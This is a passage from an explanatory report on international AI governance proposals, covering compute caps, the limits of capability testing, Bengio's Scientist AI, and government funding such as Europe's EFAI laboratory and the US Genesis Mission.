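The ceiling may be impossible to measure. Aguirre set his cap of 10^27 operations above what any AI system had used by March 2025, and Kaplan's figures for Claude suggest that developers can advance the frontier while staying well below it. Aguirre expected that governments might have to lower the cap, or regulate by capability or risk instead if computing power stopped being a useful measure. Hausenloy and colleagues also call for a falling threshold. But nobody yet knows how to establish the most that a model can do, so although a capability test can prove that a system exceeds the ceiling, it can't quite prove that a system complies.

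A low ceiling on computing power could even make one of these designs, the Scientist AI, less safe. Bengio and colleagues expect it to become more reliable with more computing power, because its answers would get closer to the correct probabilities. If they are right, its charter should limit what the system may do and how people may use it, rather than its size.

### Which designs have money or legal standing?

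European governments have started to fund a version of the scientific design. On 2 December 2026, seven of them and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative to create a research laboratory with public computing power and private investment (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). The seven are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The laboratory has over €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

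That is about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues asked for. The new laboratory will work on frontier models, partly to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers. This aim has no obvious end point, because reliance can always fall further and can rise again whenever a foreign model pulls ahead.

The Commission had already announced a shared resource for using AI in science, called RAISE. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argued that the Commission's initiatives fell far short of a real CERN for AI and that Europe needed a single large research centre. Such a centre might not need a new treaty. Petropoulos and colleagues think Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to set up joint research bodies, would be a natural legal basis.

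In the US, an executive order set up the Genesis Mission, which uses federal laboratories to support AI for science. The government has also funded some defensive work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, and announced the winners in August 2025. The contest was a small example of a bounded project, with a defined task, independent judges and a final date.

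Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the Scientist AI, but the design has no state mandate. The designs that would restrict governments most have made the least progress. The White House accord and the American executive orders contain no cap like Aguirre's. MAGIC remains a proposal, and Hausenloy and colleagues chose not to assess whether it was politically feasible. Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue its work on an international project, but it published the draft treaty in case some event suddenly makes governments want one.
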